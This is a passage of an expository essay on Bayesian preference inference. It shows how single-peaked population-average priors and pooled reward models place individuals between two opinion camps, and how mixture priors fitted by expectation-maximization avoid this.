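# Why Population-Average Priors Misrepresent Individuals on Polarized Questions

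## How a system guesses one person's values from everyone else's

Preference inference means estimating what a person values from a record of their choices. Recommendation services, market researchers and developers of AI assistants all do it. Because the record is usually short, they supplement it with data about other people. The system starts with an estimate based on the population, then adjusts it as the individual's answers come in. This works very well for many quantities, but it can work badly on questions that divide a population into two camps, because the average of the two may be a position that hardly anyone holds. The starting estimate is then wrong for nearly everyone.

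Suppose a user has given an assistant three answers: she thinks patients should be free to refuse treatment, she puts great weight on a doctor's duty to preserve life, and she doubts that paperwork protects vulnerable people. The assistant must predict whether she thinks the law should let a doctor help a terminally ill patient die. Her answers are consistent with either view, so the assistant has to base its prediction on other information.

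That something else is the prior: what a system assumes about a person's values before that person has answered anything. The likelihood is the probability that someone with given values would produce the answers the system has seen. Combining the two yields the posterior, the system's belief about the person once her answers are in. The rule for combining them, Bayes' theorem, fits on one line:

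$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". For each possible view, the system multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. In an invented example, 60 percent of earlier users wanted to permit assisted dying and 40 percent opposed it. One in ten supporters gave the same three answers as this user, compared with three in ten opponents. The products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for support and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for opposition, so the posterior probability that she opposes it is two-thirds. Her answers make opposition more likely than support even though the prior favored support. The prior still affects the result, since the same answers would have given a probability of three-quarters if the prior had been even.

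Most opinions come in degrees, so it is more useful to picture a person's value as a position on a line, and the prior as a curve over that line whose height shows how common each position is.

### Why other people's answers help

The curve often comes from a hierarchical model, which treats each person's values as drawn from a population distribution. Fitting the model to the data estimates that distribution and each person's values together.

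A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, describes partial pooling as a middle ground between two extremes. Complete pooling assumes everyone is the same, which amounts to zero variance in the population, while no pooling assumes people are unrelated, which amounts to infinite variance. A hierarchical model does partial pooling and determines the amount from the data. The more people appear to differ, the less each person's estimate draws on the others.

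Using other people's answers to estimate one person's values produces shrinkage, the pull of that person's estimate toward the center of the prior. The pull is strongest when the person has given few answers or noisy ones. Shrinkage is in a sense a distortion, but it is worth accepting because an extreme result based on little data is usually partly due to chance, and moving it toward the group removes some of that chance error.

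The classic demonstration uses baseball. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took the batting averages (the share of turns at bat that produce a hit) of 18 players after their first 45 turns in the 1970 season and predicted each player's average for the rest of the year. Using each player's own early average as the forecast gave a total squared error of 17.56, on a transformed scale that evens out the noise. Shrinking every average toward the group average cut the error to 5.01 and gave a better forecast for 15 of the 18 players.

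Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. Efron and Morris had included him on purpose because he was an unusually good hitter and would be a hard case for the method. He was batting .400, and shrinkage lowered his forecast to .290. He then hit .346, so the shrunken forecast missed by slightly more than the raw one.

His case matters more for values than for baseball, because the mathematical guarantee behind shrinkage covers only the total error over the whole group, not the error for any one member. Efron and Morris calculated that, in a group of this size, the expected squared error for a single unusual member could reach 4.6 times what it would be without shrinkage. As a partial remedy, they capped how far shrinkage may move any one estimate. This cut the worst case to about 1.5 times and kept 80 percent of the reduction in total error.

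The same method has been used outside sport. In *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, Morris (1983) described it as "borrowing strength from the ensemble" and collected applications that included local income estimates, law school admissions and false fire alarms in New York. In each one, a compromise between the individual record and the group estimate predicted new data more accurately than the traditional methods did. There is therefore a good case for borrowing from the group when a person has given few answers, but how a system should do so remains an open question.

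### Three things that go by the name of population average

People use the phrase "population average" loosely for at least three different starting points:

1. A pooled model gives every user the same estimate and learns nothing about individuals.
2. A population-average prior has a single peak, at the average of a population sample. Each person's estimate starts there and can move away as answers arrive.
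3. The full population distribution, used as a prior, keeps whatever shape the population has. If there are two camps, the prior has two peaks.

In the baseball data, a completely pooled model leaves out differences between players. The Stan tutorial's version gives all 18 players the same .27 chance of a hit, with an 80 percent interval from .25 to .29. The interval is narrow because it covers only uncertainty about the group's common rate, under the assumption that all players share one. Nine of the 18 players batted outside that interval over the rest of the season, according to Efron and Morris's figures.

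The population-average prior is a much more serious candidate. It usually takes the form of a bell curve, or Gaussian, which Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, describe as the shape that springs to mind when one is in doubt about an unknown distribution. That habit has a respectable defense when a statistician knows the population's true average and spread but assumes the wrong shape. Morris states a theorem that, with bell-shaped noise, a bell-shaped prior has the same expected squared error whatever the real shape is, so a population with two peaks cannot make it perform worse than its user expected. Under the same theorem, a prior with the correct shape does at least as well. Since the bell curve's error averaged over everybody is no larger than expected, any complaint about it has to concern the accuracy it gives up relative to the correct shape,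 and which people bear the errors.

The full distribution of a group's actual values is the ideal prior in one precise sense. Suppose a rule estimates each person's values from that person's own data, using the same formula for everyone. Its average loss over the group equals its expected loss for one person whose values are drawn at random from the group's actual values, a result Koenker and Gu present as the Fundamental Theorem of Compound Decisions. The best such rule therefore uses the actual distribution of values as its prior. Nobody observes that distribution, so the prior has to be estimated from people's noisy answers.

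In an example by the statistician Herbert Robbins, which Koenker and Gu retell, people fall into two camps, with true values of −1 and +1. The system gets one noisy reading per person, with noise of standard deviation 1. If it knows nothing about the population, it can assign each person to a camp by the sign of their reading, and it will misplace about 16 percent of people. But it can estimate the size of each camp from the average of all the readings. If that average implies that three-quarters of people are at +1, a better rule is to assign +1 to anyone whose reading is above −0.549, which cuts the error rate by about a fifth.

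Only the majority camp gains, though. In the same set-up, its error rate falls from 16 percent to about 6, while the minority camp's rises to about 33. Even the correct prior favors the larger camp when each person has given only one noisy answer. But in this example it never places anyone at zero, a position nobody holds.

The objection that population averages misrepresent individuals thus applies to pooled models and population-average priors, but not to starting from the full distribution. People can still estimate that distribution badly, or reduce the result to a single number halfway between the camps.

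### Contested, polarized and bimodal

How much this matters depends on how opinions are distributed, and everyday words for disagreement don't distinguish between several kinds of distribution. A question is contested when large shares of the population give opposing answers to it, but the views behind those answers may be close together or far apart.

"Polarized" has more than one meaning in the literature. In *The Good Society*, Kenworthy (2025) distinguishes between people moving toward the extremes and people sorting into distinct groups, such as political parties. He argues that Americans have sorted without moving toward the extremes. Here, a population is polarized if its members hold positions far apart, whether or not those positions form clusters.

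A distribution is bimodal when it has two peaks, with most people near one of two positions and few between them. Polarized opinion isn't always bimodal, since views spread evenly from one extreme to the other put many people far apart without forming peaks. A bimodal distribution also doesn't require extreme views, because two tight clusters can sit on either side of a moderate position. The choice of prior depends on whether the distribution has two peaks.

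A close vote is poor evidence of voters' values. Kenworthy reproduces two charts by the political scientist Morris Fiorina, each showing a different electorate. In one, most voters are on the left or the right and few are in the center, while in the other most are in the middle. Both electorates produce a close election.

When a vote splits 50/50, the population average can be quite a good guess of an individual's view or a useless one, depending on how opinion is distributed. In a hypothetical example, opinion runs from −3 to +3 and everyone above zero votes yes. If half the people sit at −2 and half at +2, the average is zero, and guessing zero misses everyone by 2 points. If opinion instead follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the vote is still 50/50, but the same guess misses by only 0.4 points on average.

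The wording of a question affects how divided Americans look on abortion. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether a legal abortion should be possible in each of six circumstances. Fiorina's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2024) reports that respondents split nearly evenly on the more elective circumstances, such as not wanting more children, while large majorities say yes to the traumatic ones, such as rape. The average respondent accepts about four of the six, and a large plurality accepts some but not all. Someone who saw the results for only one elective item would think the country was evenly divided. Still, that plurality leaves room for many people who accept none or all, and Fiorina's wider claim that the public has not polarized is disputed. *America's Polarized Public* (2013), a reply to him in The American Interest, calls the theory that polarization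 belongs to political elites "deeply flawed".

The method of measurement can also affect how many peaks appear. Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024), in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, ran choice experiments with about 300 people each and estimated what share of peers would have to back something before each participant did too. For one energy policy, the estimates formed two peaks, at 0 (support it regardless) and at 1 (never support it). For a messaging app, they were spread more evenly. However, the method sets every estimate below 0 to 0 and every estimate above 1 to 1, which by itself piles up estimates at the ends. The policy result shows that few participants were open to persuasion by their peers, but it is weaker evidence that their underlying attitudes formed two clusters.

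### From scores to choices

The likelihood in the assisted-dying example came from an invented tally of earlier users. Real systems need a formula for it, and for AI assistants the formula usually concerns pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same request and picks the one they prefer. People find this easier than scoring a response out of ten, and it avoids the problem that two people who like a response equally may score it differently.

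The Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, turns such choices into scores. Each response has a score $s$, and the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

When A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50 percent chance that the person picks A. That chance rises to 73 percent if A leads by 1 point, 88 percent if it leads by 2 and 95 percent if it leads by 3. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. The formula allows for inconsistency, since someone who favors A will sometimes pick B, and more often when the scores are close. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses the same curve in a hierarchical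 model of moral dilemmas.

The likelihood of a user's answers is the product of the probabilities of her individual choices. Suppose she compares a reply that leans toward permitting assisted dying with one that leans against it, does this for three such pairs, and picks the permissive reply twice. If she scores the permissive reply 2 points higher in each pair, she picks it with probability 0.88, so the probability of her three choices, in the order she made them, is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.09. If she scores it 2 points lower, the probability is about 0.013. Her choices are therefore about seven times as likely in the first case, and the system multiplies this ratio by the prior odds to get its updated estimate.

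A reward model is trained on human comparisons to score how much people would like an AI system's response. In its basic form it is a pooled model, which gives each response one score for all users. Suppose half the users favor response A by 3 points and the other half favor response B by 3 points. A wins half the time, so the best-fitting score difference is zero. The fit would be the same if everyone were indifferent between A and B, and with only one comparison per person, nobody could tell the two populations apart.

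## Why a single-peaked prior places people between two camps

Unlike a pooled reward model, a population-average prior lets each person's answers move her estimate away from the center. But if she gives only a few noisy answers, her estimate may still fall in the gap between the camps. A short formula gives the size of this effect.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose opinion runs along a line with the population average at zero, and a person's true position is θ. The system assumes that positions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance A, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The person gives n answers, each equal to θ plus independent random noise of variance v. Averaging the answers divides the noise variance by n, so the average answer, ȳ, has noise variance v/n.

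Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

$$\text{posterior} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\theta^2}{2A}\right) \times \exp\left(-\frac{(\bar{y}-\theta)^2}{2v/n}\right)$$

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, so its highest point is also its mean. At that point the slope is zero, which requires θ/A = (ȳ − θ)/(v/n). Solving for θ gives the estimate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{A}{A + v/n} \times \bar{y}$$

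The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate falls between zero and the person's average. The fraction rises toward 1 as n or A grows and falls as v grows. Morris writes the same rule using the share of the distance that shrinkage removes, V/(V + A), where V is the noise variance of the person's average.

Everyone who has given the same number of answers gets the same fraction, whatever those answers were. The formula uses only the population's average and variance, so it treats a population with two peaks the same as a bell-shaped one with equal variance.

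Collecting data from more people doesn't fix this. Vu, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction*, prove that if the true distribution is a mixture of bell curves and the system fits a single one, the fit still converges to the correct mean and variance. When the noise is normal, as it is here, the individual estimates can be poor even though the fitted parameters are correct.

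### A worked example with graded answers

Suppose half the population is centered at −2 and half at +2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each camp. The total variance is 4.25, of which 4 comes from the distance between each camp and the average and 0.25 from differences within camps. Suppose also that the noise in one answer has variance 9, which is large enough that about a quarter of the people in the positive camp will give a first answer below zero.

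For a woman whose answers average +2, the fraction after one answer is 4.25/13.25, or 0.32, so her estimate under the normal prior is 0.64.

The correct prior has two components, one for each camp, and the calculation has to consider both. If she belongs to the positive camp, her answer matches the camp's center and her estimate is 2. If she belongs to the negative camp, the shrinkage formula applies around −2 with variance 0.25, which gives −2 + (0.25/9.25) × 4 = −1.89. An answer of +2 is about 2.4 times as likely to come from the positive camp as from the negative one, so the probabilities of membership are 0.704 and 0.296. Her estimate is the weighted average, 0.704 × 2 − 0.296 × 1.89 = 0.85. (The general formula for any number of components works the same way.)

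| Answers, averaging +2 | Estimate, normal prior | Estimate, correct prior | Probability of positive camp, correct prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.71 | 92% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 99.9% |

Only about 0.1 percent of this population is within half a point of the center, but a bell curve with the same mean and variance puts 19 percent there. After three answers, the normal prior's estimate of 1.17 is more moderate than about 95 percent of the woman's camp. The problem is smaller after ten answers, when the estimate is 1.65, because about a quarter of her camp is below that.

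How long the normal prior keeps a person's estimate between the two camps depends heavily on how noisy the answers are. With a noise variance of 1 instead of 9, a single answer of +2 would bring the estimate to 1.62. The effect matters for systems with few or unreliable answers, and much less for those with a long, consistent record.

The normal prior is also most accurate for people near zero, where there are few people. Vu and colleagues show that its expected squared error grows with the square of a person's distance from zero. In this example, after one answer, that error is 0.93 for someone at zero and 2.77 for someone at +2 or −2. With the correct prior, the errors stay small around the center of each component, because each component pulls estimates toward itself.

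For the same reason, the normal prior can also place people too far from the middle. If a person's ten answers average +3, the normal prior puts her at 2.48 and the correct prior at 2.22. She probably belongs to the positive camp, with noise pushing her average up. But the normal prior has no peak at +2, so it pulls her estimate only toward zero, and that pull is weak.

### A wrong prior and a wrong summary

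After one answer, the correct prior also gives an estimate in the gap between the two camps, 0.85, although hardly anyone holds a position near there and the prior assigns those positions very little probability. The estimate is an average of two possibilities, a 70 percent chance of a position near 2 and a 30 percent chance of one near −2.

The two separate errors are starting from a prior with the wrong shape and reporting the posterior mean when the posterior has two peaks. Correcting the prior alone moves the estimate from 0.64 to 0.85. Changing the summary alone has no effect here, because a normal prior produces a bell-shaped posterior, whose mean, median and highest point are all 0.64. Correcting both moves the estimate to 1.73 if we report the posterior median, or to about 2 if we report the highest point.

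In *REBayes*, the guide to their software for fitting priors to data, Koenker and Gu (2024) describe the same ambiguity in a population concentrated at 0 and 2. The posterior mean pulls readings below 0 up to 0 and readings above 2 down toward 2, but for a reading in between, it has to account for both. The software reports the posterior mean by default, but users can choose the median or the most probable value instead. Robbins's rule for sorting people into camps at −1 and +1 amounts to choosing the median. It always picks a side because his loss is the absolute distance between guess and truth, and the only guesses he allows are −1 and +1.

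A system can also report the probability that the person is on one side instead of giving a single position. Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis*, focus on one such probability, the chance that a true value has the opposite sign to its noisy measurement. For a simulated population with two tight camps at −1.5 and +1.5, they plot the probability that the true value is at least zero.

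Ignatiadis and Wager point out that the posterior mean has a special mathematical structure that makes it unexpectedly easy to estimate from a sample, while in the worst case estimates of the sign probability improve extremely slowly as the sample grows. Their two-camp population was a fairly easy case, though. A standard method gave reliable 90 percent intervals there, which they attribute partly to luck, but it failed badly in a single-peaked population with many true values close to zero. That makes some sense, since it is harder to tell which side people are on when many of them are barely on either.

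In the worked example, the wrong prior does less damage if a system only has to identify which side a person is on. The normal prior favors the correct side from the first answer, but it understates the probability. It gives the woman a 65 percent chance of being above zero after one answer, 81 percent after three and 97 percent after ten, while the correct figures are 70, 92 and 99.9 percent.

### Yes-or-no answers

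Many records contain only yes-or-no answers, so θ is now a person's probability of saying yes to questions on some topic. Suppose θ is 0.9 for half of a population and 0.1 for the other half. The population average is then 0.5, although no one in the population has that probability.

The usual prior for a probability is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). After x yeses in n answers, its posterior mean is

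$$\frac{x + a}{n + a + b}$$

as *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (2026) derives. The prior thus acts like a yeses and b noes that the person never gave. Beta(10, 10) has a single narrow peak at 0.5 and adds ten of each. After five yeses in a row it gives 15/25, or 0.60. Under the correct prior, five yeses are 59,049 times as likely from someone in the 0.9 camp as from someone in the 0.1 camp, and the estimate is 0.90. Even after 20 answers, 18 of them yes, Beta(10, 10) gives only 0.70.

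Most of this failure comes from the prior's spread. Beta(10, 10) gives people's rates a standard deviation of 0.11, but the true figure is 0.40. In the graded example, the normal prior had the right variance but the wrong shape. Here, errors in variance and shape are harder to separate because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. No symmetric prior with a single peak at 0.5 can have a variance above 1/12 (0.083), the variance of the flat prior Beta(1, 1). The true variance is 0.16, which a beta prior can match only if it is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1, as Beta(0.28, 0.28) is.

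| Prior | Estimate after 1 yes | Estimate after 5 yeses | Average squared error, 1 answer | Average squared error, 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.145 | 0.103 |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Beta(0.28, 0.28), right variance | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.058 | 0.016 |
| Correct two-camp prior | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.058 | 0.005 |

The errors in the table are averages over everyone in the population and every set of answers they might give. A system that used no prior and took each person's share of yeses as its estimate would have an average squared error of 0.018 after five answers. The tight prior's error is nearly six times as large.

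After one answer, the prior with the right variance and the wrong shape does exactly as well as the correct one. This follows from a general result about moments, the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on over the population. If a person has given t answers, s of them yes, the likelihood is θ to the power s times (1 − θ) to the power t − s, and the posterior mean is

$$\frac{E\left[\theta^{s+1}(1-\theta)^{t-s}\right]}{E\left[\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{t-s}\right]}$$

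where E stands for the average over the prior. Multiplying out the brackets leaves powers of θ no higher than t + 1 in the top line and no higher than t in the bottom line. The posterior mean after t yes-or-no answers therefore depends only on the first t + 1 moments of the prior. Two priors that agree on those moments give the same estimate, however different they look.

After a single yes, the formula reduces to the average of θ² divided by the average of θ. The average of θ² is the variance plus the square of the mean, so the estimate is (0.16 + 0.25)/0.5 = 0.82 for every prior with mean 0.5 and variance 0.16. This holds even if 36 percent of people answer yes half the time and the rest are split evenly between always answering yes and always answering no.

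In this example, the priors also give the same estimate after two answers, because they are all symmetric around 0.5 and the first two moments of a symmetric prior determine the third. The estimates first differ after the third answer. If all three answers are yes, the two-camp prior gives 0.90, the U-shaped beta gives 0.92, and the prior with the undecided group gives 0.94.

Understating the spread therefore makes estimates worse from the first answer, while getting the shape wrong makes them worse later. This distinction is less sharp with graded answers, because the size of an answer carries information that a bare yes does not. That is why the normal prior and the correct prior gave different estimates (0.64 and 0.85) after one answer of +2, even though their means and variances match. On average, though, understating the spread still does more harm at first. After one graded answer,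 a normal prior with the right variance has an average squared error less than 2 percent above that of the correct prior, compared with 24 percent for a normal prior with a variance of 1 instead of 4.25.

Getting the spread right requires more than one answer per person. In *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, Li and Yang (2026) study how to correct probability forecasts on many questions when each has only a few known outcomes. In its simplest form, this is the same mathematical problem with questions in place of people. They compare a population in which everyone's θ is 0.5 with one in which half the people always say yes and half always say no. As in the reward-model example, the two populations can't be distinguished using one answer per person. But after a yes, the best estimate of that person's θ is 0.5 in the first population and 1 in the second. The safest compromise is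 to guess 0.75 after a yes and 0.25 after a no, which adds 1/16 to the average squared error in either population.

In general, n answers per person reveal n moments of the population, but computing the posterior mean requires n + 1, so the system always lacks one. Li and Yang prove that the missing moment adds at most 2⁻ⁿ to the average squared error, or less than 0.008 at seven answers, provided the system has the exact frequency of each pattern of answers. With only one to three answers, the added error can be large. In one U-shaped population that they work through, it equals the unavoidable error after one answer, half of it after two and a fifth after three.

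### When the midpoint is the right answer

The case for reporting a midpoint is that it minimizes expected squared error. For any guess g,

$$E\left[(\theta - g)^2\right] = \text{posterior variance} + (\text{posterior mean} - g)^2$$

The guess g affects only the last term, which is zero when g equals the posterior mean. Koenker and Gu therefore treat the posterior mean as the optimal rule under squared error loss.

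For the woman with one answer of +2, a guess of 0.85 has an expected squared error of 3.40, compared with 4.73 for a guess of 2. The guess of 2 does worse because there is a 30 percent chance that she belongs to the other camp. In that case it misses by almost 4 points, and squaring makes that miss count about 15 times as much as a miss of 1. When the camp is unknown and the goal is to avoid very large misses, it is right to guess near the middle.

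Judging by squared error also favors the bell-shaped prior, because Morris's theorem shows that such a prior performs no worse than its user expects if it has the right mean and variance. The theorem extends beyond bell-shaped noise to several other kinds of data, including yes-or-no answers with a beta prior. It therefore covers Beta(0.28, 0.28) in the example above but not Beta(10, 10), which has the wrong variance. In the graded example, though, the correct prior still cuts average squared error by 2 percent after one answer, 13 percent after three and 43 percent after ten. Morris also warns against choosing a prior carelessly. He says that adding a pitcher's batting average to those of the 18 baseball players would probably harm the estimates for both the pitcher and the original 18.

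Whether squared error is the right measure depends on how the system will use the estimate. It suits totals, because posterior means averaged over everybody give the correct population average. Counting people after assigning each one to a camp can overstate the majority. In Robbins's example, where three-quarters of people are at +1, the best assignment rule puts about 79 percent of all people there, because it misplaces the minority more often.

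The posterior mean also suits forecasts of a person's next answer. After one yes, the correct two-camp prior gives a posterior mean of 0.82, which is exactly the probability that her next answer is yes (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Reporting 0.9 would be overconfident. But 0.82 should not be read as a description of her, since nobody in the population says yes 82 percent of the time.

Squared error is a poor measure when the system has to act on one position and a near miss is no better than a wide one. Suppose a user will accept a reply only if it lies within 1 point of her own view. Before she has answered anything, a reply at zero satisfies about 2 percent of the population, while a reply aimed at either camp satisfies about 48 percent. After she gives one answer of +2, a reply at the correct posterior mean of 0.85 has a 27 percent chance of satisfying her, while a reply at 2 has a 67 percent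 chance. In both cases, the reply between the camps has the lower expected squared error, but most people in either camp would reject it.

Choosing a camp isn't always better than giving a bland reply. The system would have a 30 percent chance of giving this user the opposite of her own view, which might be much worse on a question such as assisted dying. It could instead set out both positions or ask her more questions first. Two more answers that kept her average at +2 would raise the probability that she is in the positive camp from 70 to 92 percent.

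Whether a system should ask someone another question depends on how uncertain its estimate of that person is. Under the normal prior, the posterior variance after one answer is 2.89 for everyone, whatever they said. Under the correct prior, it is 4.03 for someone who answered 0, who could easily belong to either camp, and 1.22 for someone who answered +6. Another question is therefore far more useful for the person who answered 0, but a system using the normal prior would treat the two people alike.

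## How mixture and clustered priors work

The correct prior in the graded example was a mixture of two bell curves, one for each camp. A mixture prior has several components, each with its own center, spread and share of the population. The system can use it to estimate both which group a person probably belongs to and where she stands within that group.

### The mixture formula

A mixture prior with J components is a weighted sum:

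$$g(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j \, g_j(\theta)$$

Here g_j is the curve for component j, π_j is that component's share of the population, and the shares add up to one. Muralidharan (2010), in *An Empirical Bayes Mixture Method for Effect Size and False Discovery Rate*, shows that the posterior is also a mixture, so the system can treat each component separately and then combine the results.

For each component, it calculates the estimate it would give if it knew that the person belonged there, m_j. It also calculates f_j(y), the probability that a member of that component would give the answers y that she gave. Her estimate is

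$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_{j} w_j m_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\pi_j f_j(y)}{\sum_k \pi_k f_k(y)}$$

The weight w_j is the probability that she belongs to component j. It depends on the component's share and on how well the component predicts her answers.

If component j is a bell curve with center μ_j and variance A_j, its estimate is

$$m_j = \mu_j + \frac{A_j}{A_j + v/n} \, (\bar{y} - \mu_j)$$

This is the earlier shrinkage formula with the component's own center in place of the population average. Vu and colleagues point out that a single bell curve is the special case with one component, and that it always pulls estimates toward the overall mean, whereas a mixture need not. In our example, the camps are again at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each answer has a noise variance of 9. If a woman's ten answers average +1.5, the mixture puts her at 1.87, which is further from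 the population average than the average of her own answers. The single bell curve puts her at 1.24.

Each camp's share of the population matters a lot when a person has given few answers. Suppose only a fifth of the population belongs to the positive camp and a woman gives one answer of +2. Under the mixture prior, she has a 37 percent probability of belonging to that camp, and her estimate is −0.44, on the opposite side from her answer. A single bell curve fitted to the same population gives nearly the same estimate. The two estimates diverge as she gives more answers. After three answers averaging +2, the mixture gives 1.06 and the bell curve 0.35.

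### Robbins's two-point problem

The simplest mixture has components with no spread at all, as in Robbins's problem, where each person's true value is −1 or +1 and the system gets one noisy reading, y. If a share p of people are at +1, the odds that a given person is one of them are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{2y}$$

The factor e^{2y} is the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at y. The system should choose +1 when the odds exceed one, which means when y is greater than −½ log(p/(1 − p)). With p = 1/2 the cut-off is zero, so the system chooses the sign of y. With p = 3/4 the cut-off is the −0.549 given earlier, so it chooses the sign of y + 0.549.

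The average reading should be close to 2p − 1, so Robbins estimated p by adding 1 to the average and halving the result. The cut-off for one person therefore depends on everyone else's readings too, even though their values don't influence hers.

One argument for the sign rule, which Koenker and Gu set out, is that it has the lowest error rate in the worst case, an even split. Estimating p instead is slightly less accurate if the split is close to even and much more accurate if it isn't. But it misplaces a larger share of the minority as the split becomes more uneven. With 90 percent of people at +1, the cut-off moves to −1.10 and the overall error rate falls to 7 percent, but the rule misplaces 54 percent of the minority, more than a coin toss would.

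### Fitting the components

In practice the centers, spreads and shares are all unknown, and so is each person's membership. If the system knew who belonged where, it could estimate the components by averaging. If it knew the components, it could work out who probably belonged where. Expectation-maximization, the method Muralidharan uses, gets around this by alternating:

1. Start with a guess at the components.
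2. For each person, calculate the probability of belonging to each component, using the weight formula above.
3. Re-estimate each component from everybody's answers, counting each person in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose six people's answers average −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. There are two components of equal size, and people's averages scatter around their component's center with variance 1. Only the centers are unknown, and the first guesses are −0.5 and +0.5.

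| Round | Centers | Probability that the person at +1 is in the positive component |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ±0.50 | 73% |
| 1 | ±1.57 | 96% |
| 2 | ±1.97 | 98% |
| 3 | ±1.99 | 98% |

The positive center settles just under 2, the average of the three positive people, because the person at −1 still counts toward it slightly.

Expectation-maximization can fail if the starting guess is poor. If both centers start at zero, everyone has a 50 percent chance of belonging to each component, so both centers are re-estimated as the population average and stay there. Each round improves the fit, but the method can stop at a solution that is only the best among nearby ones, so it is usually run from several starting points. Muralidharan also penalizes some combinations of shares to make the fit more stable.

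Muralidharan's baseball example shows what a fitted mixture looks like and why it needs careful interpretation. He fitted beta mixtures to players' records from the first half of the 2005 season and predicted the second half. For 486 non-pitchers, the fit collapsed to a single component centered on a batting average of about .255. For 81 pitchers, it gave two components, centered near .084 and .191, and this result held up under different starting points and numbers of components. Muralidharan suggests that pitchers may come in two types. However, predicting the pitchers' overall average for every pitcher gave a somewhat smaller error than the two-component prior (0.127 against 0.156, where using each player's own first-half average scores 1). With 64 pitchers in the test, the difference could easily be chance. The mixture method had the lowest error of the methods compared for non-pitchers,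 but modeling several groups can't explain that result, since the method found only one group.

### Mixtures for rankings

Some systems collect rankings instead of scores. The Mallows model does for a ranking roughly what the bell curve does for a number. It has a central ranking ρ, and other rankings become less likely the further they are from it:

$$P(r) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{m} \, d(r, \rho)\right)$$

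Here m is the number of items, d is a distance between rankings, and α controls how tightly people cluster around the center. One common distance is the number of pairs of items that appear in opposite orders in the two rankings.

Suppose half of a population ranks three policies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Any central ranking disagrees with exactly one half on each pair, so all six possible central rankings fit equally badly. The best single Mallows model therefore sets α to zero and assigns every ranking the same probability, which is the same failure as the pooled reward model's.

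A mixture gives each group its own central ranking and α. If α/m is 1 and the centers are the two camps' rankings, someone who answers A, B, C has a 95 percent chance of belonging to the first camp, and someone who answers B, A, C has a 73 percent chance. *BayesMallows* (Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues, 2019) describes software that fits such mixtures, even when people have ranked only some of the items or only compared pairs. The software handles contradictory comparisons (A over B, B over C, C over A) by allowing for mistakes.

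### Choosing the number of components

The simplest way to choose the number of components is to fit models with different numbers and compare them. Adding components always improves the fit to the existing data, so the commonly used Bayesian information criterion subtracts a penalty for each extra parameter. Another option is to plot how far people are from their cluster's center as the number of clusters grows, and stop where the curve flattens. Sørensen and colleagues did this with 5,000 Japanese adults' rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They chose five clusters, though they acknowledged that the flattening was "not clear-cut".

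A Bayesian alternative treats the number of components as an unknown with its own prior. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, call this a mixture of finite mixtures. The model draws the number of components, then their shares, then their centers and spreads, and finally assigns each person to a component. Fitting it to data gives a probability for each possible number of components.

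Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, applied a model of this kind to the sushi survey, using the respondents' ratings as well as their rankings, and found eight classes. So the same 5,000 people form five groups or eight, depending on the model and which answers it uses. Pearce and Erosheva had chosen a prior that favored a moderate, easily interpreted number of classes, and its expected value was also eight. The prior probably had limited influence with so many respondents, but I would not read either number as a fact about Japanese taste.

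Dirichlet process mixtures allow infinitely many components, of which any finite sample uses only some. According to *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017), the expected number in use before seeing any data grows roughly as α log(n/α), where n is now the number of people and α is a setting of the model. With α = 1, that is about 7 groups for a thousand people and 14 for a million. Miller and Harrison found that these models tend to add tiny spurious clusters. On simulated data from three groups, their own model settled on three, while the Dirichlet process mixture did not settle on any number, although the two gave very similar estimates of the overall distribution. *From here to infinity* (2017) presents sparse finite mixtures as a compromise, in which the analyst sets a generous number of components and some can end up empty when the model is fitted to the data.

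All of these methods depend on the components having the right shape. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular finite number of components goes to zero as data accumulate. If a real camp is a little lopsided, no finite set of bell curves matches it exactly, and with enough people the model adds another small component to correct the mismatch. Limiting the number of components doesn't help much, because the estimate typically ends up at the limit.

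As a service gains users, the number of "camps" may therefore keep rising even if nobody's views change. The harm depends on how the system uses the components. Muralidharan notes that very different mixtures can imply almost the same distribution of answers, and that with continuous measurements the posterior mean depends only on that distribution. The system can therefore predict a user's position well even with the wrong number of components, but telling her that she belongs to group six of eight is much harder to justify.

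### Hard clusters, soft mixtures and other descriptions of a population

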